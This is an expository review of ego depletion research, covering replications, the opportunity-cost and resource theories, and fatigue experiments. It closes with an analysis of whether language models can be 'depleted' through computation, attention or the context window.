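### Forty minutes instead of five

Dang and colleagues (2021) noted that most experiments used first tasks of less than ten minutes, and that a few smaller ones with an hour or more of work had found medium to large effects. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, therefore used a much longer first task. The 2,078 participants, in 14 samples around the world, did a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a Go/No-go task, in which they had to respond quickly to most signals but hold back for certain ones. Some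 samples were tested in laboratories and others online.

This time ego depletion was clear, with effects of 0.31 to 0.35. Results varied between samples no more than chance would produce, and they were more than 700 times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. With an effect of that size, a random person from the comparison group would outscore a random person from the depletion group about 59 times in 100. The effect is still only about half the average in the 2010 meta-analysis, where most experiments used much shorter first tasks.

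The new experiment used different tasks from the earlier projects as well as a longer one, so the difference in results may not be due to duration. A better test would vary only the length of the first task. Wolff et al. (2019) designed an experiment of this kind with 709 people, but their longest tasks lasted 16 minutes.

The result does not rule out boredom or loss of interest either. Looking away from flashes for 40 minutes is tedious, and people who are fed up may press the wrong key through carelessness. How much of the effect this could explain depends on what the comparison group did. A group doing an easy version for the same length of time could be just as bored, or more so, while a group with a short or entertaining task would start the Go/No-go task interested as well as rested. In *Bored into depletion*, Wolff and Martarelli argue that unnoticed boredom has affected experiments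 throughout this field and partly explains the inconsistent results. A convincing experiment would match the groups for boredom as well as time, or at least measure boredom before the second task.

### What Baumeister and Inzlicht made of it

Baumeister thinks the 2025 result should settle the matter. He argues that most failed replications did not make people tired, so they did not test the theory. He counts the multi-laboratory record as two complete successes and two partial ones, and considers ego depletion perhaps the best-replicated finding in social psychology.

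This count is generous. One of the complete successes seems to be the Stroop experiment, with an effect of 0.10. The partial successes rely on later or unplanned analyses, including a reanalysis of the 2016 data in which people who had become more depleted did worse. Vohs and colleagues found something similar among people who said the demanding first task had tired them. But the researchers asked about tiredness only after the second task, and someone who had just given up on that task might well have blamed the first. Baumeister also says that an editor made the team bury its positive result in an online supplement, but the effect of 0.08 appears in the paper's abstract.

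Baumeister is right that the failed replications didn't tire people much. In the 2021 projects, the demanding tasks raised reported tiredness by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. But if a few minutes of self-control is too little to produce ego depletion, the original experiments shouldn't have worked so well either. Baumeister could reply that resisting chocolate in front of an experimenter is more taxing than pressing keys. He notes that the multi-laboratory replications that succeed in social psychology mostly involve live interaction. However, the letter task on paper, with an experimenter present to explain the puzzles, did little better than the computer tasks.

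Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, also finds the 2025 result convincing, but he thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue. He argues that ego depletion was distinctive because it claimed that brief acts of self-control use up a special resource, and that an experiment with 40 minutes of hard work can't support that claim. He says the vast majority of the more than 1,000 ego depletion studies relied on short tasks and would have to be redone. Detecting the new effect reliably would take about 320 people per experiment. Inzlicht discloses that he once collaborated with Dang on a methods paper, and he also helped develop the rival process model.

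Inzlicht has the stronger argument about the old studies. Replication Index's *Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?* examined 166 articles and found that 69 per cent of the reported tests were significant, although the strength of the results suggested that only 13 per cent should have been. This doesn't show which findings are false, or even that most of them are, so it is safer to call the old studies unreliable than dead. Inzlicht also overstates his case when he says that fatigue usually takes hours to appear, since the 16-minute task described earlier tired people and slowed their reactions. And he mentions the two replications that found no significant effect in their main analyses but not the Stroop project that did.

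The two men now largely agree about long tasks. Both mention medical staff who clean their hands less often as their work goes on, and both welcome longer experiments. They still disagree about whether the result vindicates ego depletion, which depends partly on what the term means.

### A worse score and an empty store

Even a reliable drop in performance doesn't show that a resource was depleted. After 40 minutes of looking away from flashes, people might make more errors because a resource has run low, because by-products have built up, because they are saving energy for the journey home, or because they feel they have done enough for what they were paid.

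Defenders of the effect accept this. Cunningham and Baumeister wrote that even hundreds of supportive findings would not prove the limited-resource model, and in 2021 Dang and colleagues said their result provided little evidence about the mechanism.

The 2025 experiment is also a poor test of the idea that all self-control draws on one store. Both of its tasks require people to stop an automatic response to something on a screen. Performance on the second task would fall even if 40 minutes of stopping such responses tired only that ability. The original theory made a much broader prediction, that resisting chocolate would affect persistence at puzzles. Testing that prediction with a long first task would require a second task that shares little with the first except the need for self-control.

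Both a simple version of the opportunity-cost theory and most physical theories predict the failed replications, so the failures don't show that fatigue is a signal of opportunity cost. The simple opportunity-cost theory predicts them because whatever the first task was occupying becomes free as soon as the task ends. A theory based on slowly accumulating waste would predict almost no effect from a five-minute task, because five minutes is little more than 1 per cent of the time that Wiehler and colleagues' participants worked before the final measurements of glutamate.

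Opportunity-cost theorists had also offered their model partly as a better explanation of ego depletion. If brief self-control has almost no after-effects, theories have less to explain. Carter and McCullough argued in 2014 that researchers should establish whether the effect exists before refining theories about it. The replications also produced some evidence against a motivational explanation. The process model implies that people should be less motivated after using self-control, so Vohs and colleagues asked participants how motivated they had been during the second task and how much they had wanted to do well. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had done the demanding first task averaged 5.25 and the comparison group 5.14.

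## Experiments that could tell the theories apart

Paying tired people more can restore their performance. In *A multifaceted investigation of the link between mental fatigue and task disengagement* (Hopstaken et al., 2015), people worked for two hours, during which their performance fell, their pupils narrowed and the P3, a brain wave linked to attention, weakened. All three measures rose again when the researchers raised the rewards. *Shifts in attention during mental fatigue* (Hopstaken et al., 2016) interprets related results as evidence that tired people are weighing costs against rewards rather than running out of a finite store of energy.

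The effect of rewards on tired people fits both families of theory. One of the commentaries on Kurzban and colleagues' model points out that a depletable resource can also be allocated rationally. A household running low on money before payday might stop eating out but still pay for car repairs. In the same way, a tired person could be conserving a resource until a bonus makes it worth using.

Their simplest versions make different predictions in other situations:

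| Situation | If a resource runs down | If fatigue signals opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus makes tired people work harder, then ends | They do worse afterwards than people who had no bonus | The bonus has no later cost |
| The alternative improves but the work stays the same | Fatigue doesn't change | Fatigue rises and performance falls |
| The alternative gets worse but people get no rest | Fatigue doesn't change | Fatigue falls |

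### Does a bonus have a cost later?

Suppose two people each have 60 units of some resource left after a morning's work. One is offered a bonus and uses 30 units on the next task, while the other gets no bonus and uses 10. They start the afternoon with 30 and 50 units, so under a depletion theory the one who had the bonus should do worse or hold back more, although both have spent the same time on the same tasks. If fatigue is only a signal of opportunity cost, the two should be equally willing to work once the bonus ends.

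Direct tests of this prediction are hard to find. In 2006, Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley tested something close to its reverse in experiments on conservation. People who held back effort on one task did better on the later task they were saving it for, as a depletion theorist would expect. But these experiments belong to the older self-control literature, which has replicated poorly.

Researchers have more often asked whether tired people must try harder than rested people to earn the same bonus. *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion* (Mlynski, Roth and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2016 brain-scanning experiment by Luethi and others in which tired people with an incentive did as well as rested people on a Stroop task. The tired people had more activity in a frontal region linked to the task, which might mean they were making up for reduced ability, but activity in one region does not directly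 measure effort.

Mlynski and colleagues measured systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure with each heartbeat, which tends to rise when people try harder because the heart contracts more forcefully. In their preregistered experiment, 172 people spent 21 minutes either on three demanding tasks, which got harder as participants improved, or on nature films and very easy sums. Everyone then did 200 Stroop trials. Half of each group could earn 2 cents for every correct answer, up to €4.

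The conservation theory predicts that tired people with a bonus will try hardest, because they have to compensate for a low store. The process model, in which self-control shifts people's motivation towards enjoyment, predicts that tired people without a bonus will try least. The table shows how much blood pressure rose above its resting level and how many more errors people made when the word and ink colour differed than when they matched.

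| First task | Bonus | Rise in blood pressure (mmHg) | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No | 1.65 | 12.1 |
| Demanding | No | 1.45 | 12.1 |
| Easy | Yes | 4.61 | 12.5 |
| Demanding | Yes | 3.98 | 10.9 |

Only the bonus reliably affected blood pressure, and nothing reliably affected errors. If anything, tired people with a bonus tried slightly less hard than rested people with one, the opposite of what the conservation theory predicts. The demanding tasks did tire people, who rated their fatigue at 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.9 in the other group (d = 0.90). People can evidently feel much more tired without trying less or doing worse on the next task.

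This is better evidence against large effects than against small ones. Among people without a bonus, the data are compatible with ego depletion of up to about d = 0.37, so they don't contradict the effect of just over 0.3 that Dang and colleagues found in 2025 after a longer first task. The results also fit a simple opportunity-cost theory, in which the first task should leave no after-effects. But the experiment ended with the Stroop task, so it didn't test whether a bonus leads to worse performance afterwards.

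An experiment with a third task could tell one group about a bonus before the second task and give the other group the same sum as a surprise afterwards. Both groups would have earned the same amount, but only the first would have had a reason to push themselves. Adding a third task without this comparison would not be enough, because people who have just earned a bonus may put less effort into unpaid work that now seems a waste of time, and this would look like depletion.

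Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of physical effort in *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*. People squeezed a handgrip for 6, 8 or 10 credits at a time and rated their tiredness after each squeeze. In one experiment, 40 people knew the reward in advance, and higher rewards led to larger increases in tiredness. In another, 40 different people learned the reward only after squeezing, and the researchers found no such effect.

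Müller and colleagues suggest that people exert themselves more for a reward they know about and so tire faster, as a depletion theory predicts. However, in the experiment where higher rewards made people more tired, the rewards didn't reliably make them squeeze harder, so this explanation is incomplete. Repeating the experiment with mental arithmetic instead of squeezing would be a much better test of Kurzban and colleagues' theory, because that theory is about mental effort.

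### Better alternatives, same work

Changing what people give up tests an opportunity-cost theory more directly. In *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, Otto and Daw (2019) changed the value of people's time. In their first experiment, 32 people had 20 minutes to make as many judgements as they could about which of two squares contained more dots. The reward for a correct answer drifted between 5 and 95 cents. When recent rewards had been high, each second was worth more, because finishing one trial sooner brought the next reward closer.

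People answered faster and less accurately when the average reward was higher. The effects were small. A rise of one standard deviation in the average reward reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points and made answers about 4 milliseconds faster. Otto and Daw found the same pattern with 50 people who responded to a circle's colour while ignoring its position, and with 33 people who switched between judging colours and patterns.

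In the switching task, people made more mistakes when recent rewards had been high. Haste alone doesn't explain these errors, because slower answers were no more accurate than fast ones. Otto and Daw take the errors as a sign that people were putting in less mental effort, perhaps by reflex.

This is some of the best evidence that the value of time affects mental effort. But the alternative to each trial was another trial of the same task, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of alternatives such as a phone or a daydream. The researchers also didn't measure fatigue. The reward for the current trial had no detectable effect, although people should try harder when that reward is unusually high. Otto and Daw note that their main prediction holds whether or not effort uses energy, so confirming it doesn't rule out depletion.

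A choice between work and leisure is more relevant to fatigue. *The effect of opportunity costs on mental fatigue in labor/leisure trade-offs* (Dora, van Hooff and colleagues, 2022) reports four preregistered experiments, with 430 people in total, that tested whether a more valuable alternative makes people more tired. Participants repeatedly rated their fatigue and chose between a paid task and unpaid leisure. Designs like this can help separate the theories. If fatigue signals opportunity cost, attractive leisure should make work more tiring. But it should also tempt people to work less, which ought to leave them less depleted. The drawback is that people who choose more leisure no longer have the same workload as everyone else.

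Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, compared work with doing nothing. In the easy task, people saw four digits one after another and added 1 to each, so that 3, 7, 1, 9 became 4, 8, 2, 0. In the hard task they added 3, which gave 6, 0, 4, 2. The third option was to sit in front of the words "do nothing" for ten seconds. Each person made 60 choices between pairs of these options. The analysis included 49 people online and 51 in a laboratory, where they handed over their phones and sat alone in a room with only a computer.

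People chose the hard task more often when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was the easy task. The odds of choosing the more demanding option were also about two and a half times as high in the laboratory as online. This makes sense if people who choose to do nothing at home are free to do something else. However, people weren't randomly assigned to the two settings, and those who signed up for a laboratory session may have been keener to work.

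The alternative affected what people chose, but not how well they did the sums. Embrey and colleagues argue that these results don't support Kurzban's theory, because almost any theory of choice allows choices to depend on the options available. The ratings were mixed. In the laboratory, people found the easy task less boring when the alternative was doing nothing, as the theory predicts. But they also found both tasks more demanding in that case, perhaps because any sum seems like hard work compared with sitting still.

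Participants also became less willing to choose the more demanding option as the session went on. The odds of choosing it fell by about 1 per cent with each choice, or by nearly half over 60 choices. If better alternatives make people tire faster, the decline should have been steeper online, but the researchers found no difference.

*On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs* (Embrey, Mason and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test so far, which consisted of three experiments. In the first, the researchers varied how much money people could earn from an alternative task. This had no effect on how effortful or boring people found the main task, or on how well they did it. In the other two, the researchers varied how enjoyable the alternative was. This may have changed people's ratings of effort and boredom, but it didn't change their accuracy or speed.

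These results count strongly against the original model, which predicts that performance should fall, but less so against the weaker claim that alternatives affect how a task feels. That claim also fits Geana's finding that people are more bored by a gambling task when something more interesting comes next.

A defender of the model could say that people already found daydreaming more rewarding than anything the researchers offered, so improving what the researchers offered would make no difference. This is possible, but to test it, researchers would need to measure how much people value daydreaming.

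Embrey and colleagues suggest instead that people avoid hard tasks partly because they dislike making mistakes. This would make many comparisons between hard and easy tasks difficult to interpret, because hard tasks usually produce more errors as well as requiring more control.

### Does it matter what people believe about willpower?

If self-control depends on a physical store, believing that willpower is unlimited shouldn't stop the store from running down. Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton (2010) reported that only people who thought of willpower as limited showed ego depletion. In their first study, 60 people did a letter-crossing task and then a Stroop task. Many psychologists took the result as strong evidence against the resource theory.

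Miyake and Carruth (2023), in *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, found a probable error in the analysis. Each person had answered 24 difficult Stroop trials, 1,440 in total, and the reported statistics suggest that the researchers treated these answers as independent. But 24 answers from one person are much weaker evidence than one answer each from 24 people, because someone who is good at the Stroop task will get most trials right whatever they believe about willpower.

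Later studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Miyake and Carruth reviewed 13, including the original, and judged that only one, with 126 participants, clearly supported it. Eight found no significant effect of belief, and two found more ego depletion among people who thought willpower was unlimited. The studies that found no significant effect were generally larger, with a median of about 276 participants compared with 126 in the others. Miyake, Carruth and another colleague had also failed to replicate the original study in a preregistered experiment with 187 people.

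The review covers only published studies and doesn't estimate an average effect, so beliefs may still matter a little. But even a reliable effect of beliefs wouldn't refute the conservation theory. A driver who thinks the tank is nearly empty will drive more slowly to save petrol, even if the tank is half full. People who believe that willpower runs out might save it in the same way. The effect would count only against the idea that the amount of willpower left directly determines how well people perform.

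### Measuring fatigue every few seconds

Most experiments ask people how tired they are only a few times, which makes it hard to tell what changed their answers. In *Computational mechanisms underlying the dynamics of physical and cognitive fatigue*, Matthews, Pisauro and colleagues (2023) asked after each of 234 trials. On each trial, people chose between working for 6, 8 or 10 credits and resting for 1 credit. Fifty-seven people worked by squeezing a handgrip, and 40 others by adding and subtracting a series of numbers in their heads.

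The researchers modelled fatigue as the sum of two parts. One part is recoverable, rising with work and falling during short rests. The other is lasting, and short rests don't reduce it. If E is the difficulty of a trial, then:

after work: recoverable fatigue rises by α × E², and lasting fatigue rises by γ × E²

after rest: recoverable fatigue falls by θ, and lasting fatigue stays the same

The values of α, γ and θ vary from person to person. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.01 and θ is 0.9, and someone does 40 problems of difficulty 3. Each problem adds 0.9 points of recoverable fatigue and 0.09 points of lasting fatigue, so the total rises by 39.6 points. Forty rests would remove the 36 recoverable points and leave 3.6. After five such rounds, the person would have 18 points of fatigue that short rests couldn't remove.

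Models with both parts fitted the ratings better than models with only one. The fit was extremely close, but a close fit was easier to get because the rating scale started each time at the person's previous answer and most people's ratings rose steadily. "Lasting" means only that pauses of a few seconds didn't help; the experiment didn't test whether half an hour's rest would.

The average changes in fatigue, on a scale from 0 to 100, show an important difference between the two kinds of work:

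| Trial | Handgrip | Mental arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | −1.65 | +0.21 |
| Easiest work | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Medium work | +1.06 | +0.31 |
| Hardest work | +2.66 | +0.56 |

Resting clearly helped people who had been squeezing the handgrip, but not those doing arithmetic. One reason may be that the "rest" in the arithmetic experiment was adding up six zeros. It needed hardly any cognitive control, but people still had to watch the screen and select the right answer.

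Fatigue rose by nearly 50 points over the arithmetic session, even though resting always paid 1 credit and the rewards for work stayed in the same range. An opportunity-cost theory can therefore explain the rise only if something else changed, such as participants growing more curious about what was happening outside the experiment. A build-up of by-products would explain it more easily, but so would growing boredom.

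People got 18 per cent of the sums wrong, and their fatigue rose about half a point more after a wrong answer than after a right one. They rated their fatigue before finding out whether they were right, so disappointing feedback can't be the reason, though they may have sensed that they had made a mistake. Some sums may also have been harder than others of the same official difficulty, which would make them more tiring and people more likely to get them wrong.

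Matthews and colleagues modeled people's choices by assuming that an offer of R credits for work of difficulty E is worth R − k × E², where k is how much the person dislikes effort. If k is 0.3, an offer of 10 credits for work of difficulty 4 is worth 5.2, which is better than resting for 1 credit. If k doubles to 0.6, the same offer is worth only 0.4, so the person should rest.

In the handgrip experiment, the best model was one in which k rose with fatigue, as it would if fatigue made effort count more heavily against a reward. In the arithmetic experiment, the best model was one in which k rose after mistakes, and rose more when the person had missed a larger reward. A separate analysis found that people chose to work less when they felt more tired, but the result was only just statistically significant.

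The role of mistakes fits an opportunity-cost theory quite well. People got about 35 per cent of the hardest sums wrong and earned nothing for those, so an offer of 10 credits was worth about 6.5 on average. Someone who gradually realises this should become less willing to work, even if their ability hasn't changed. This differs from the opportunity cost that Embrey and colleagues tested in 2025, because here the value of the current task falls while the value of the alternative stays the same.

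In the experiments by Müller and colleagues, people couldn't choose when to rest, so tired people couldn't skew the comparison between work and rest trials by resting more. Both kinds of trial lasted equally long, but fatigue rose after work and fell after rest, so physical fatigue doesn't depend only on time. The same may not be true of mental fatigue, because in Wiehler's day-long experiment people reported similar increases in tiredness whether their tasks were hard or easy.

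None of these experiments separates rest from a change in what people could be doing. A person who stops squeezing a handgrip or doing sums gives their brain or muscles time to recover, but is also free to think about something else. To separate the two, researchers could have people do an hour of mental arithmetic, expecting that they could leave early for something enjoyable. They could then tell half of them that leaving early was no longer possible, and have everyone carry on without a break. If the people who lost the option became less tired as soon as they heard the news, recovery couldn't explain it, because there would have been no time for a store to refill or waste to clear. The announcement might also annoy them, so the researchers would need to measure their mood.

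## Can a language model be depleted?

A language model's network does no work on a conversation between messages, so a gap gives it a rest without freeing it to think about something else, which is hard to do with a person. If using the model depletes it, a long gap between messages should improve its answers.

Depletion requires a store that shrinks with use, performance that depends on how much is left, and recovery with rest. A runner's sugar stores meet all three conditions. A printer cartridge meets only the first two, because the pages get fainter as the ink runs low but the ink doesn't come back when the printer sits idle. A notepad meets only the first, since writing uses up its pages but the handwriting is no worse on the last page than on the first.

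In a language model, the store could be the weights, the computation that goes into each token, or the room left in the context window.

### The weights and the chips

A language model's performance depends on its weights, which conversations don't change. Companies use the same weights to answer thousands of people at once, so if use wore them down, answers would be worse in chats started in the evening than in those started in the morning.

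The chips that run the network slow down when they overheat and speed up again once they cool, so their speed meets all the conditions for depletion. But a slower chip still carries out the same calculation, so the answer is delayed but no worse.

### Does every token get the same computation?

Only part of the computation a language model does for each token is fixed. Every token passes through all of the network's layers in the same order, so the depth never changes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that each weight also contributes about one multiplication and one addition per token. A network with N weights therefore needs about 2N operations per token to use them all.

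The rest of the work depends on how much text there is. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets the new token draw on the tokens before it. A list of d numbers represents each token (d is the width of the network here, not an effect size). Comparing the new token with one earlier token takes about d multiplications and d additions, and mixing in information from that earlier token takes about as many again. With L layers, a token at position n needs roughly this many operations:

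2N + 4Lnd

Suppose a network has 7 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The table shows the number of operations in billions.

| Position in the text (n) | Using the weights (2N) | Attention to earlier text (4Lnd) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| 10,000 | 14.0 | 5.2 | 19.2 |
| 26,700 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 |
| 100,000 | 14.0 | 52.4 | 66.4 |

A language model uses about four and a half times as much computation on the hundred-thousandth token as on the thousandth. If fatigue in a model came from having less computation available, the model should become less fatigued as it works.

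The idea that computation per token is fixed probably dates from when texts were short. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) left the attention term out of its estimates of training computation because it mostly dealt with texts of 1,024 tokens. At that length, attention adds less than 4 per cent in the example above, but in long enough texts it accounts for most of the computation. According to *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023), making the training texts of a 170-billion-parameter model 3,072 times longer would multiply the total computation by about 163, even if the total number of tokens stayed the same.

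Some published formulas have 2Lnd instead of 4Lnd. One reason is that they give the average for a whole text, and the average token has only half of the text before it, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025) shows. In the example above, the average for a text of 100,000 tokens would be about 40 billion operations per token.

Other designs use different amounts of computation. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so N in the formula counts only the weights in use. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a network whose total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, so each token takes about the same amount wherever it appears. Qwen3-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, combines a similar method with standard attention. None of these designs gives later tokens less computation than earlier ones.

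A language model does more computation per token as the text gets longer, and the operations used for one token aren't taken from the next, so computation per token isn't a store that runs down. The extra operations don't necessarily improve the answers, because they go into searching the longer text rather than into extra layers.

### Is attention a budget?

Engineers sometimes describe language models in terms of depletion. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* compares them to people, who have limited working memory, and says they have an "attention budget" and that "every new token introduced depletes this budget by some amount".

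The metaphor has some basis in how attention works in a language model. When the model writes a token, each part of its attention mechanism divides a total of 100 per cent among the tokens in the text. A sentence's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose that a relevant sentence has a weight of 100 and that 1,000 irrelevant ones have a weight of 0.01 each. The relevant sentence gets 100/110, or 91 per cent. Adding one misleading sentence with a weight of 100 reduces that share to 100/210, or 48 per cent, which is a much larger drop than the 1,000 irrelevant sentences caused.

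The network divides up 100 per cent of its attention afresh for every token it writes, so what it gave to an earlier sentence doesn't reduce what it can give now. When there is more text to attend to, each part gets a smaller share on average, but the total available stays the same.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested whether the length of a text or competing information within it makes a language model worse at recalling a fact. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code at the end. Liu filled the rest of the text either with neutral material, such as random numbers, or with similar sentences about secret codes, some of which gave a different code for the river.

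A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered at least 96 per cent of the questions correctly with neutral filler, even in texts of 32,000 tokens. With rival sentences, it answered only 11 to 21 per cent correctly in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The two kinds of text were equally long, so they took up the same amount of the context window and required the same computation.

In shorter texts, five small models got 97 to 100 per cent right when only the correct sentence mentioned the river's code, and 25 to 52 per cent when at least one other sentence did too. The share of attention on the correct sentence explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how badly the models did, while text length explained 2 to 8 per cent. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so this doesn't prove that losing attention caused the errors.

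Longer input can sometimes lower a model's performance. On a multiple-choice exam, adding about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 59 per cent to 36 per cent, while ordinary neutral text lowered it only to 57.5 per cent. Blank space doesn't contradict anything, so rival statements can't be the whole explanation. Such input may also have been rare in the model's training data.

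### Does a full window make answers worse?

The room left in the context window is the best candidate for a store, because it shrinks as a conversation goes on. Models also tend to do worse with more text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on texts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model's score was 10.4 percentage points lower on the longer texts, though one model's score did not drop.

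To show that the remaining room matters, however, researchers would have to separate its effect from those of the text's length and content. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) comes closest to claiming such an effect. It reports that the scores of Qwen models fell by 45.5 per cent when the text reached about half the maximum window. But half the window was about 64,000 tokens, so the fall could depend on the proportion filled or on the length of the text. The paper attributes the fall to training that prepared the models mainly for short and medium texts.

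A model's score can also drop suddenly because the text no longer fits in its context window. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Most declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, and some fell sharply after that. GLM-4.7 scored 30.1 at 128,000 tokens and 7.0 at 256,000, presumably because its window holds only about 200,000. This is a real limit, but it resembles missing information more than fatigue.

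*FronTalk* (2026), a test in which models build websites over a long conversation, found in a sample of 12 conversations that shrinking the context window could improve Claude Sonnet 4's work, even with a limit of only 10,000 tokens. If the model's performance depended on how much room was left in its context window, a smaller window should have made its work worse.

The most fatigue-like behaviour comes from models that search the web. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, gave difficult research questions to four large models with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As the searches got longer, the models more often stopped and reported that they couldn't find the answer, or gave a wrong answer that they marked as uncertain. They did this long before the window was full, and even on questions they usually answered correctly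 in other attempts.

This resembles tired people's reduced willingness to continue. But among searches of the same length, models generally stopped this way more often when a larger share of their steps had failed. Length also mattered among searches with similar shares of failed steps.

Telling the models to carry on made almost no difference. On one set of questions, GLM-4.7 gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer in 58.2 per cent of its attempts, and in 57.8 per cent when prompted to continue. When the researchers had the model replace its history with a summary each time the text reached 32,000 tokens, the figure fell to 1.4 per cent. The record of its failures had made the model stop while it was still able to search. With the summaries, it searched more than twice as much and its accuracy rose from 33.8 to 49.0 per cent, although it now reached a limit without answering in 41.6 per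 cent of attempts.

### Correcting the past

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran an experiment that separates the content of a model's history from its length. They gave models a dictionary in which each word stood for a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task is a little like Arai's mental arithmetic, but with much easier sums.

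Nearly all the models got the first sum right, but their accuracy fell as they went on. Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong, and measured the models' accuracy on the hundredth turn. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on the hundredth turn, but smaller ones still did worse than at the start.

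A depletion theory can't explain this. The models with good and bad histories had the same weights, had apparently done the same number of sums and had about the same room left in their context windows. Only the correctness of the text differed. Secretly correcting Arai's earlier answers probably wouldn't have refreshed her.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training, which rewards a network for continuing a text in the most likely way. The most likely continuation of a list full of errors is another error. Models that had learned to reason in writing before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing earlier turns reduced it in the other models.

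### Recovery or a new start?

A pause in a chat restores nothing. If someone leaves a chat at 150,000 tokens and comes back the next morning, the model works from the same 150,000 tokens, and its probabilities for the next token will be the same apart from tiny rounding differences. A new chat makes the whole context window available again, whether the user opens it a second or a year later.

Whether opening a new chat counts as recovery depends on what we think was tired. If it was the network, it had nothing to recover from, since the same weights could have been producing good answers in other conversations the whole time. If it was the conversation, the new chat replaces it without restoring it. A person who wakes from a nap still remembers the problem they were working on, whereas opening a new chat is more like giving the problem to an equally skilled colleague who has never seen it.

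A harder case is compaction, in which a model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled its window and continues from the summary in a new one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, keeps the summary and the five files the model used most recently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a system in which the model also keeps notes and can search its earlier windows. The model in the new window is like a colleague with good handover notes, and the user sees the work continue.

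Compaction helps by changing the text, not by letting time pass, so pasting the old text back in should bring the problems back at once. Sleep is arguably similar in that people wake up with the gist of the previous day and without most of its details, but reminding a well-rested person of everything they did yesterday wouldn't undo a night's sleep.

The context window is a resource that is occupied rather than used up, since removing text frees the space at once. The wrong answers and failed searches that accumulate in the text resemble a build-up of by-products more than a shrinking store, although rest would not clear them.

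### An index of "cognitive fatigue"

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to measure fatigue in language models. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) define cognitive fatigue as a gradual loss of coherence, calibration and reliability while a model writes a long text. Calibration here means that the model's confidence in the next token is neither too high nor too low. They studied nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and combined three signals into a Fatigue Index between 0 and 1.

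One signal is the share of last-layer attention that goes to the beginning of the prompt (up to 64 tokens). A low share suggests that the model makes little use of its instructions. Another is drift, the distance between the network's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt. The third is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one token, and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

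The researchers convert each signal into a penalty between 0 and 1. For attention, the penalty is 1 minus the share. Drift counts as a fraction of a fixed cap. Entropy has no penalty between 3.8 and 5.0, and below that range the penalty is (3.8 − entropy) / 3.8. The index is then:

0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

Suppose that 10 per cent of attention goes to the prompt, entropy is 1.9, and drift is half of the cap.

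| Signal | Penalty | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.360 |
| Entropy | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Drift | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| **Fatigue Index** | | | **0.660** |

The warning system turns on at 0.50, so this model would count as fatigued.

The main experiments used OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, to answer 27,405 questions from three well-known collections. The index rose sharply over the first five tokens and then more slowly, towards about 0.94. It correlated strongly with how much the model repeated itself (0.82 to 0.86), but the correlation was only about 0.4 when the researchers used just the first 20 tokens.

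The index was also good at picking out the most repetitive quarter of the answers to one collection. A random answer from that quarter had a higher index than a random answer from the rest about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for entropy alone. Attention has the largest weight in the index but did worse than guessing on this test (31 per cent). Marwah and colleagues say they gave it that weight because it reflects whether a model follows instructions, which repetition doesn't measure.

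These results show that the index detects repetition, but repetition is a narrow kind of fatigue. The index also partly measures the repetition it predicts, because a model stuck in a loop usually gives the next word a very high probability and so has low entropy. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge this overlap.

The sharp rise in drift at the beginning is another reason for doubt, because a person would not be exhausted after five words. Drift is zero at the end of the prompt by definition, so it can only rise from there. When the prompt was long (1,446 tokens), attention to its beginning was close to zero from the start of the answer. A high score can therefore reflect how much the model had to read before it wrote anything.

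The healthy range for entropy is questionable too. All nine models had an average entropy below 3.8, so the index would penalise a typical moment from any of them. Llama-2-13B-Chat had the lowest average, 0.31, and often used stock phrases to refuse requests. Marwah and colleagues call this "safety fatigue", but a model that learned to refuse in training may do so in its first sentence.

They justify the form of the index with five axioms. For example, the index must rise when any signal gets worse, stay between 0 and 1, and be a sum of separate contributions. They describe the axioms as design requirements for a useful warning system, not as laws about what happens inside a model, and they call fatigue an intentional analogy. The axioms don't explain why models deteriorate or show that anything runs out.

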